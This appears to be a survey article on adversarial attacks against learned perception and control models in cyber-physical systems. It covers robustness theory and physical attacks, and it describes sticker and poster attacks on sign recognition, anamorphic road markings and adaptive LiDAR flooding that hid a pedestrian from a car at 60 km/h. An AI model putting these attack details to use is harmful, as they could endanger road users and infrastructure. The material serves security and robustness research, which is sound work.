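# Adversarial vulnerabilities of AI in cyber-physical systems, and research on robustness, interpretability and safety by design

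## Cyber-physical systems and the learned models inside them

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense a physical process and act on it. Examples include cars, drones, factory robots, power grids and water treatment plants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *cyber-physical systems CPS* (2016) lists traffic management, manufacturing, health care and energy supply among the uses. Another entry, *cyber physical systems*, adds that the behaviour of such a system depends on its physical parts as much as on its computing. For example, the same braking program stops a car sooner on dry asphalt than on ice.

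Engineers once wrote by hand all the rules connecting sensing to action, and they still do for much industrial equipment. A learned component replaces some of those rules with a model fitted to data. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses such components in its cars. It completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, according to regulator's data that Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October, as Stumpf (2026) writes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. However, people can deliberately mislead learned models, sometimes with just a sticker.

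### One signal through a self-driving car

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a driverless car. The first stage is sensing, in which cameras record an image, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and LiDAR times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. The next stage, perception, turns these measurements into objects. A detector locates the person, and a tracker links that detection to the ones from earlier frames. Most driverless cars combine data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion.

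Meanwhile, localization estimates the car's position, usually by comparing satellite signals, motion sensors and LiDAR with a detailed map. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, in this case a firm slowdown, and control converts that plan into a steering angle and a brake command. Actuation, the last step, applies the brakes. The car slows, which slightly changes what the cameras record, and the cycle starts again.

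*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a "systematization of knowledge" survey of security research, found that industry kept these stages in separate modules because modules are easier to debug and to constrain with safety rules. It described single networks that go from camera to steering as demonstrations only. Cars must still do the job of each stage, but the stages no longer always correspond to separate programs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model whose two main parts are a fast encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, and a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, for rare or puzzling scenes. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show a single decoder that then produces both the predictions about other road users and the driving actions.

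*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, assumes the modular layout and leaves out the newer merged designs. Its conclusions about how errors travel from sensor to wheel may therefore not apply to every car now on the road.

### Drones, robots, grids and water plants

Drones and ground robots use much the same chain but rely on its parts to different degrees. A drone depends heavily on its inertial measurement unit, the sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, because it must constantly correct its balance. The low-level controllers in PX4, a widely used autopilot, run at 400 cycles per second, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

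In infrastructure, learned models are mostly used for monitoring and advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner bodies, describes their use at each level of operational technology, the computers and controllers that run industrial plant. At the lowest level, sensors and valves supply data. Some of the local controllers above them run small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. Supervisory systems use models to detect early signs of equipment problems, and site-wide systems use them to predict maintenance needs and recommend actions to operators. Large language models appear mainly in the business offices at the top level, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not be used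 to make safety decisions".

Grid companies also use learned models to forecast demand, and network defenders use them to detect intruders. An attacker may therefore want to suppress an alarm rather than take over a control. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tank of sulphuric acid with a learned anomaly detector. An attacker could slightly alter correlated readings, such as the flow in and out, so that the detector registers no anomaly while the tank overflows.

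### What attackers can touch, know and want

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Researchers seldom specify who the attacker is, since a prankster and a hostile state's technicians can use the same sticker. In most studies the researchers themselves act as the attackers, and real attackers may use cruder methods. NIST (2025) cites an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The analysts found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal perturbation. Phishing differs greatly from driving, but the finding is a reason not to assume that real attackers will use laboratory methods.

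There are four places to interfere:

- **The scene.** An attacker can put up a poster, project an image onto a wall or leave an oddly shaped object on the road.
- **The sensor.** Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR, forged satellite signals, or sound that shakes a motion sensor all produce false measurements. This is sensor spoofing.
- **The data link.** The network that joins the parts of a car commonly lacks built-in security, according to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation. It also describes attacks on messages between vehicles, and on the timing that keeps sensors in step.
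- **The training data.** Whoever can add or change training examples can influence the model before anyone installs it.

Shen and colleagues collected attacks on driving systems, most of them from 2017 to 2021. Of these attacks, 63.0% altered the scene and 27.8% attacked the sensor directly. Only 11.1% needed access to the system's internals or its development.

A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a black-box attacker knows at most its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between. In the same survey, two thirds of the attacks were white-box and 9.3% were black-box. White-box tests are a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but they reveal less about what a roadside attacker without access to the model could do. Such an attacker can still use transfer, since an attack made against one model often works on another that the attacker has never seen.

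NIST distinguishes three aims an attacker may have: making a system give wrong outputs, making it unavailable, and extracting private information. Almost all the research on autonomous driving concerns wrong outputs. The attacker may want to cause a crash, a traffic violation, or a stopped car that blocks traffic.

### Five kinds of attack

*Evasion* alters the input while the model is in use, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In an experiment that NIST describes, researchers put black and white stickers on a road sign, and a vision model misread the sign, though a person would not have. A printed pattern made to cause such errors is called an adversarial patch.

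*Poisoning* alters the training data. For example, if a utility retrains its demand-forecasting model every month on household meter readings, someone who falsifies enough readings this month distorts next month's forecasts.

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, then gives the output the attacker wants. One attack in Shen and colleagues' survey used a roadside billboard as the trigger for a driving model.

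The other two terms describe an attack's effect on an object detector, regardless of the method. A *hiding attack* makes the detector miss a real object. For example, a pattern on the back of a parked van can make the detector report an empty lane. An *appearing attack* makes the detector report an object that does not exist. Well-timed laser pulses can add a ghost vehicle to a LiDAR scan, which may cause the car to brake hard.

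### What a moving machine changes

Someone who attacks an image classifier on a server can often edit every pixel and try again a thousand times. Physical attackers have less freedom, because a printed patch stays the same while the distance, angle and light change as the camera approaches. Zhang and colleagues stress how precisely the attacker can shape the error, how many consecutive frames it lasts, and how close to the vehicle it appears. A tracker can tolerate one missed detection, so an attack that hides an object has to persist. Nearby objects are also harder to fake or erase, because they fill more pixels and return more laser points.

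Control systems and their defences both have little time to compute. A drone's controller running at 400 cycles per second has 2.5 milliseconds per cycle. Waymo (2026) reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so the company pairs one with a faster path. Defences that need long calculations can also be too slow. Shen and colleagues found one that could not keep up with the frame rate of the camera and LiDAR it was supposed to protect.

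Then there is feedback: what the machine does now changes what it senses next, so an attacker can plan a sequence. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this into a small piece of mathematics. They treat a car as a set of states, such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating, parking and stopped. In each state *s* the attacker tries to force an action *a* and succeeds with probability α. Otherwise the car does what it would have done anyway. The chance that the next state is *s′* is then

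P(*s′*) = α · [1 if *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · P₀(*s′* | *s*)

where P₀ describes the undisturbed car. If the attacker succeeds half the time, and the car would have started to slow in one case out of ten regardless, the chance of slowing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%. The attacker gets a reward for reaching a target state, and a larger one for reaching it sooner. Standard methods for such problems, known as Markov decision processes, then yield the best action to attempt in every state.

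In an example from Choi and colleagues, an attacker wants a car to stop. A cautious car slows for a minor fake obstacle and soon halts. A car tuned to keep moving drives around the same obstacle, even though its camera is equally wrong, so the attacker would have to fake a blockage across several lanes. Choi and colleagues also show that the best attack on a car in lane keeping can depend on how vulnerable other models are, including models the car uses only later, while decelerating or parking. The work shows how the problem is structured, but not how likely an attacker is to stop a real car, because its probabilities are assumed and it leaves out attacks that misfire and cause an action that is neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

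Finally, people can get hurt. CISA uses "safety" to mean only physical safety, and its examples are dams, chemicals and traffic. A server can withhold a doubtful answer with little harm, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe option, because stopping suddenly is also dangerous.

### Attack or ordinary failure

Low sun and a person with an infrared lamp can both dazzle a camera, and the images might look alike, but the person chooses when to do it. NIST therefore leaves ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy out of its classification of attacks. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, make the same distinction between malicious changes and natural shifts in data. If a plant changes its production process, its model may get worse without any attack, a problem that CISA calls model drift.

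The distinction affects how to interpret a good safety record. Tsui reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, with over 80% fewer crashes than average human drivers in each of three categories. That is strong evidence about ordinary failures, whose rates can be estimated from enough driving, but weak evidence about attacks, because an attacker searches for the conditions that ordinary driving almost never produces. After an accident, attacks and ordinary failures can be hard to tell apart, since the subtlest errors in Zhang and colleagues' scheme look the same as normal faults.

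### Three lines of defensive research

Robustness researchers try to keep a model's output correct when someone alters the input within stated limits. Tekeste and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the model and safety as a property of the whole system.

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model gives the outputs it does. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, suggests that operators may come to need such explanations to supervise autonomous machines at all.

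Safety by design means assuming that the model will sometimes be wrong and building the rest of the system to stay safe when it is. For example, CISA asks plant owners to be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control.

### Model-level and system-level success

An attack succeeds at the model level when the model's output is wrong, and at the system level when the whole machine behaves wrongly. If a detector misses a stop sign in most frames, the attack has succeeded at the model level, but it succeeds at the system level only if the car then drives through the junction. Shen and colleagues identify two gaps between an attack and system-level success. First, the attacker's sticker or laser must produce the intended change in the model's input, despite distance and weather. Second, the model's error must change how the machine behaves. It may not, because the car might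 miss a sign at eighty metres and still detect it in time to brake.

The main kinds of study cover different parts of that route.

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory and tests on models alone | Whether and why a model gives wrong outputs | Whether anyone could cause the error physically, and whether it would matter |
| Laboratory and track experiments on sensors | That a physical attack reaches the model | What a complete vehicle would do |
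| Closed-loop tests, where the system's actions change what it senses next | Whether the error becomes a crash or a needless stop | How faithful the simulator or test vehicle is |
| Measurements on production vehicles | What a product on sale does under attack | Why it does so, since the maker's software is closed |
| Testbeds and simulations of infrastructure | Effects on a scaled-down or simulated process | Behaviour at full scale, with human operators present |
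| Records of incidents | What has happened outside research | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |

Most of the evidence about driving comes from tests of the model alone rather than the whole system. Shen and colleagues found system-level tests in 16 of 63 evaluations (25.4%), and in only 7.4% of those on camera object detection, the most studied target. By contrast, almost every study of attacks on drones included system-level tests. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey runs to 2025, found that researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that fuses several sensors.

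## Theory and experiments on perception models alone

Researchers can study attacks on a perception model without a vehicle. They use a trained model, some images, and a program that searches for changes to the images that make the model err. These tests are cheap, and most of the theory about why attacks work comes from them.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Training a model and attacking it both rely on the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

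maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters, δ the change and S the set of permitted changes. Usually S allows each pixel value to change by at most a small amount ε. For small test photographs, researchers commonly set ε to 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. This limit is a rough substitute for requiring that a person would not notice the change.

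To find a good δ, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using only its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε, upwards if brightening it raises the loss and downwards if darkening it does. This takes a single step, but the gradient predicts the change in loss accurately only close to the original image. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step carries a pixel outside its permitted range, the program moves it back to the edge of that range, which is the "projection". With a limit of eight brightness levels, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step would take it to 109, the program sets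 it to 108.

This search might miss the most damaging change. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were all very similar. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. The similar losses are good evidence for this, but not a proof. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a model's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst permitted change, because someone may later find a stronger attack. Only certified robustness, a proof that covers every permitted change, removes that doubt.

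### Many tiny changes, one large effect

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that even simple linear models have this weakness. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker can raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, this raises the score by ε × m × n. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though each pixel value changes only by ε.

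A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and ε is one brightness step, 1/255, each value shifts the score by only about 0.00004, but together they shift it by 5.9. With the usual logistic function, a move from −3 to +2.9 raises the model's probability of "stop sign" from 5% to 95%.

Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If the weights are of similar size, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attack. A model can therefore work well on grainy camera images and still be easy to attack.

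Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they set ε to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. That change is visible, although people can still read the digits. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that a much larger network gave a photograph.

### Why models are vulnerable

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same arithmetic explains attacks on neural networks. These networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such parts are easier to train. The one-step attack supports this argument, since it made a non-linear network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, again at an ε of 0.25. However, linearity cannot be the whole explanation. If a network were linear around an image, repeating the step would gain the attacker nothing,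 but Salvatore and colleagues point out that repeated attacks work better. Mądry and colleagues even found successful changes that went partly against the original gradient.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the data that predict the right label but that people do not use. Small changes to an image can destroy or imitate these patterns, which they called non-robust features. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a model assigned them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new model on the result. To a person, this training set would look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new model classified ordinary images well, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. This helps explain why adversarial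 examples transfer between models, since two models trained on similar data can learn the same patterns.

Later researchers have disputed how much this explains. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some adversarial examples use no such features and exploit blind spots in one particular model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people do recognize, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The dispute matters for defence because a model that ignores truly predictive patterns loses some accuracy, whereas blind spots could in principle be repaired without that loss.

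A third explanation is a shortage of data. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and others, who proved that in a simple statistical model, learning to classify robustly takes many more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. The number needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of input values. An image 224 pixels square has 49 times as many input values as one 32 pixels square, so the bound is seven times higher. In practice, adding artificially generated training images makes models more robust, which fits the theory.

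Two recent explanations concern how networks represent what they have learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network can store more features than it has internal units by letting the features overlap. This works well when few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many of them, and their overlaps add up to a large false signal, as small changes to pixels do in the linear example.

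To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. When they made features rarer, the networks overlapped them more and generally became easier to attack. When they trained the networks on attacked inputs, a defence called adversarial training, the overlap fell. They could neither control overlap nor measure it directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they measured it indirectly by how accurately a second network could reconstruct ResNet18's internal activity from a few features at a time. The activity of more robust versions was easier to reconstruct. The evidence that overlap causes vulnerability therefore comes only from toy networks.

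Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. For each class, they considered all the images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images vary. Among small photographs with 3,072 values each, real pictures of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, but the images that an ordinary network confidently called "cat" varied in about 3,060. A region with that many dimensions almost fills the space of possible images, so a small change is enough to move any image into it. In their simplified model, each direction that a region lacks adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance between the region and a random image. This squared distance is about 500 for a region with few dimensions and about 50 for one that almost fills the space.

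Across 18 networks, the researchers found that the more robust ones had smaller regions that lay further from random images. Even in the most robust network, the regions had about 250 dimensions. The two measurements are not independent, because the researchers sampled each region by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. If a region is close to every starting point, the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies in every direction, so the region also appears large. The results are correlations and do not show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. Researchers still do not agree on what explains adversarial vulnerability, and several of the proposed causes may operate together.

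### Whether robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in a simple setting, no model can have the best possible accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

A made-up example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose a model can recognize stop signs from one strong cue, which is right 90% of the time and can't be flipped by a small change. It also has 10,000 weak cues, each averaging +0.03 for stop signs and −0.03 for other signs, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak cues has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a model that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every cue by 0.06 can reverse the sign of that average and make the model wrong 99.9% of the time. A model that uses only the strong cue is still right 90% of the time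 under the same attack.

It is less clear that real images work like this. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on attacked images of handwritten digits cut the error rate on ordinary ones from 0.94% to 0.84%. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off to the usual definition of robust error, which takes the worst loss near each image. Under that definition, even a model that gave the true probability of each class would not always score best, so some of the measured trade-off may come from the definition itself.

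For now, engineers who want a robust image model should still expect to lose some accuracy. The size of the loss depends on which ordinary model they compare it with, so *VanillaBench* (2026) matches robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture where possible. It reports ordinary and robust accuracy separately, because a single combined score would hide the trade-off. The comparison is rough, since 94 of its 184 matches use an architecture that is only similar.

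### Getting through the printer and the camera

A change of one brightness step is lost in printing, and an attacker on the street cannot edit the background of a camera image. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Kurakin and others showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed. Other researchers soon objected that such images failed under realistic changes of viewpoint. Athalye and others responded with a method now known as expectation over transformations.

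The method applies many random rotations, sizes and brightness levels to the pattern and optimizes the average result, rather than raising the loss on one image. Suppose one pattern always fools a model from straight ahead but never from the side, while another works 80% of the time from both positions. The first averages 50% and the second 80%, so the program selects the second.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, list two other common additions. A printability term penalizes colours that a printer cannot reproduce. A smoothness term, called total variation, penalizes large differences between neighbouring pixels. From a distance, a camera blends neighbouring points, so fine speckle turns grey while broad patches of colour remain.

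Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined averaging and printability in one formula:

minimize λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

The mask M confines the change δ to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term, weighted by λ, keeps that change small. NPS is the non-printability score. In the last term, the xᵢ are images of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match each one. J measures how far the model f is from giving the attacker's chosen label y\*, so the attacker minimizes the objective here. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs as well as artificial transformations, because artificial transformations can miss physical effects.

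### The stop-sign stickers

The researchers tested the method on two sign classifiers that they had built and had full access to. One recognized 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other used German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers tried to make the American classifier output "Speed Limit 45" and the German one "Speed Limit 80".

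In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone in a car, drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
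| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers, abstract pattern | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers, abstract pattern | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. From one position, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

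The experiment's main weakness was that the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand. A classifier only labels the cropped image, but a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as normal ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping had removed most of the effects of distance and angle. The classifiers also received images only 32 pixels square, so the stickers had to change relatively few pixels.

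When Eykholt and colleagues later tried looser, partly random crops, the attacker's label appeared in 70% of images for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. They also reported that an improved version of the method fooled YOLO without any cropping. Lu and colleagues were thus right about this experiment, but their wider claim that nobody had shown a physical attack on a detector was soon out of date.

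### Pictures that detectors take for signs

More recent attacks often target detectors directly. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an appearing attack called DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from written descriptions. Each description is of something like a stop sign, but with the features people rely on replaced, for example with a painted ghost instead of the word. DiffSign then adjusts the picture until a detector reports a stop sign. The picture could be displayed on a poster on a wall or a van.

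The researchers printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. Overall, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. For stop signs, the rate was 85.4% in sun but 47.8% at night. For speed-limit signs, it was above 96% in all three kinds of light.

DiffSign also transferred well. Ma and colleagues pasted attack images into 1,000 varied scenes and ran eight detectors on them. DiffSign, made against one of the eight, succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. SIB, an older attack that adjusts individual pixels, succeeded 98.6% of the time against the detector it was made for but no more than 20.4% against any other. Ma and colleagues also fooled sign recognition in two production cars, but write that they do not understand why the attack transfers so well.

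The features detectors use may be part of the answer. In a separate test with 100 people, the researchers removed features from generated stop signs one at a time. Without the word, people recognized a stop sign in 19% of cases and the detector did in 82%. With shape, colour, word and pattern all removed, people recognized one in 16% of cases and the detector in 54%. These results fit the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that models use predictive patterns people ignore, although the researchers generated only three attacks for each condition.

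The pictures are more conspicuous than the name "stealthy" suggests. Of 121 people in another survey, only 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought the DiffSign image was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might notice something odd without knowing its purpose.

### A painted car seen from one viewpoint

Street artists sometimes paint distorted pictures on the ground that look three-dimensional from one spot. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, used this technique, called anamorphic art, to make a flat road marking look like a car from the position of an approaching vehicle's camera. They chose the marking's dimensions by testing candidates on one detector, then tested the chosen marking on four others in CARLA, a driving simulator. They did not print the marking or test it on a real road.

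The illusion took effect only in the last few metres. The detector Faster R-CNN reported a car in every frame from about 9 metres, YOLOv5 and SSD did so from about 7 metres, and RetinaNet only at 6 metres. Shuvo and Hossain also measured success between 3 and 9 metres as a fraction of the maximum possible. The illusion scored 0.71 against Faster R-CNN and 0.27 against RetinaNet, and rain lowered the best result to 0.56. The "over 90%" success rate in their summary therefore applies only at short range in good conditions.

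Unlike the other attacks, PHANTOM uses a marking that also looks like a car to people when they view it from the right spot. YOLOv5's internal responses to the marking closely matched its responses to an ordinary picture of a car, with a correlation of about 0.97. The detector recognizes the picture correctly and lacks only the information that it is flat. Making an image model more robust to small changes would not fix that, but a sensor that measures depth could.

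The researchers also simulated a network of cars that warn one another of hazards. With 60 vehicles, the attack increased the worst-case age of safety messages from 170 to 287 milliseconds. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that a false detection triggers an emergency warning.

### How stealthy black-box attacks really are

An attacker without access to a model's internals may still be able to estimate its gradient by sending many slightly different images and observing how its confidence changes. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) asked whether such attacks survive image compression, escape automatic detection and go unnoticed by people. They compared three existing attacks with their own, ECLIPSE, which smooths its gradient estimates and uses a stand-in model to choose where to change the image. The task was to make a classifier label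 photographs of cats as dogs.

ECLIPSE had the best balance, but only 18.7% of its images kept their effect after ordinary JPEG compression, compared with 15.3% for Square, the next best attack, and 2% or less for the other two. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of 89%, but that figure is the share of images for which confidence fell by less than 0.3. The search stops once confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so a much smaller loss can undo the attack.

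A detector trained to spot altered images did no better than chance on ECLIPSE's images but identified Square's almost perfectly. In a survey of 127 people, 62.6% of ratings for ECLIPSE images were "not altered" or "slightly visible". However, Panebianco and colleagues made the survey images with a limit of 0.05 on each pixel change, half the limit they used in the compression and detection tests, so they did not show that the same images could pass all three tests.

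ECLIPSE also needed a median of 8,125 queries per image. An attacker may be able to send that many to an online service but not to a passing car, so a roadside attacker would need a printed pattern that was developed on another model and transfers to the car's. Panebianco and colleagues left printing for future work.

### What tests on recorded images cannot show

Most of these results are percentages of images or frames, and the same percentage can have very different effects on a car. DiffSign's false stop sign appeared in 47.8% of night-time frames. If those frames were scattered, a tracker might discard the detections as noise, but if they were consecutive, the car might act on them. Some production cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it briefly, so even a low percentage could be enough to affect them.

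Recorded images also lack feedback from the car's actions and data from its other sensors, so they cannot show whether braking would weaken the attack or whether radar or LiDAR data would have conflicted with the camera images.

Ma and colleagues' comparison of two attacks, SIB and DiffSign, shows that image tests can be misleading. On pasted images, SIB scored 98.6% against the YOLO v3 detector and DiffSign scored 92.8%. But in outdoor tests, SIB worked only within about 15 metres, while DiffSign worked from 30 metres. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for DiffSign in all ten runs and for SIB in none.

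## Laboratory and track experiments on cameras, LiDAR and other sensors

In sensor experiments, researchers aim lasers, lamps or patterns at a real device and record its output, whereas tests on recorded images start from data that a sensor has already delivered. Some of these experiments take place at a laboratory bench, and others on a private road with a moving car.

### How foreign pulses change a LiDAR scan

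A LiDAR calculates the distance to an object from the delay between an infrared laser pulse and its echo:

d = c · Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt the delay. The formula halves the result because the light travels out and back. A delay of 100 nanoseconds therefore means about 15 metres, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

A LiDAR pulse takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a van 30 metres ahead and return. If a stronger pulse from an attacker's laser arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the LiDAR can record a point at 15 metres instead. An attacker who repeats this in many directions can make the LiDAR detect a wall that isn't there. The attacker has to know where the LiDAR is pointing at each instant, which is possible with older models that scan in a fixed pattern.

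With the same knowledge, an attacker can hide an object by shifting its points far away, or so close that the LiDAR discards them. A cruder method, high-frequency removal, floods the sensor with rapid pulses that don't need to be synchronized with it. At a million pulses per second, one arrives every 1,000 nanoseconds, the time light takes to reach an object 150 metres away and return. Most measurements therefore contain a foreign pulse, and the object's points scatter to random distances.

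### Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses. An attacker who guesses the timing wrong by 200 nanoseconds misplaces a fake point by 30 metres, so the points scatter instead of forming a fake wall. Flooding the sensor still works because it does not depend on timing.

Pulse fingerprinting is a better defence against flooding. The LiDAR fires a pair of pulses for each measurement, varies the gap between them, and accepts an echo only if the gap matches. Makers do not publish the details, but Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, measured gaps of 250 to 450 nanoseconds on one model. They proposed that an attack succeeds with probability

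min(1, Tα / T_A)

where Tα is the timing error that the LiDAR tolerates and T_A is the time between attack pulses. If a LiDAR tolerates 50 nanoseconds, pulses 500 nanoseconds apart get through 10% of the time, and pulses 50 nanoseconds apart always do.

Firing that fast overheats the laser and weakens its pulses, and the attack fails once they are weaker than the real echo. An ordinary flood removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinting LiDARs. The researchers then let the laser cool by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. This adaptive version removed 100% of the points in a 20-degree window on one model and 96% on the other. Outdoors, it kept a detector from finding a car 12 metres away, with 98% success over 15 seconds.

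Stronger authentication would need more pulses per measurement, and eye safety limits how many a LiDAR can send. Doubling the number of pulses at the same strength would double the laser power reaching a bystander's eye, while weaker pulses would shorten the sensor's range. Sato and colleagues also note that makers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, and they urge makers to strengthen them for security.

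### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

In earlier experiments, researchers had attacked moving LiDARs at no more than 5 km/h and from no more than 15 metres. Aiming was a large part of the difficulty, since a laser pointed one degree off target misses by 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres. Some earlier systems used an ordinary camera to recognize the LiDAR's housing. When Sato and colleagues tested that approach, it worked at 5 metres and failed completely at 10. They instead used an infrared camera to find the laser light that every LiDAR must emit, and a motor to keep the attacking laser pointed at the LiDAR.

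The researchers set up the device beside a private test road, with a pedestrian standing 10 metres from it and 2 metres outside the lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards the device and the pedestrian four times at each of six speeds. The device began its attack when the car was about 110 metres away.

In tests at 60 km/h, flooding a Livox Horizon LiDAR hid the pedestrian in 100% of measurements between 30 and 70 metres, 96% between 20 and 30 metres, and 85% under 20 metres. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres, so the attack caused the misses in that range. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a car that first detects someone at that distance will probably not stop in time. The attack was no less successful at higher speeds.

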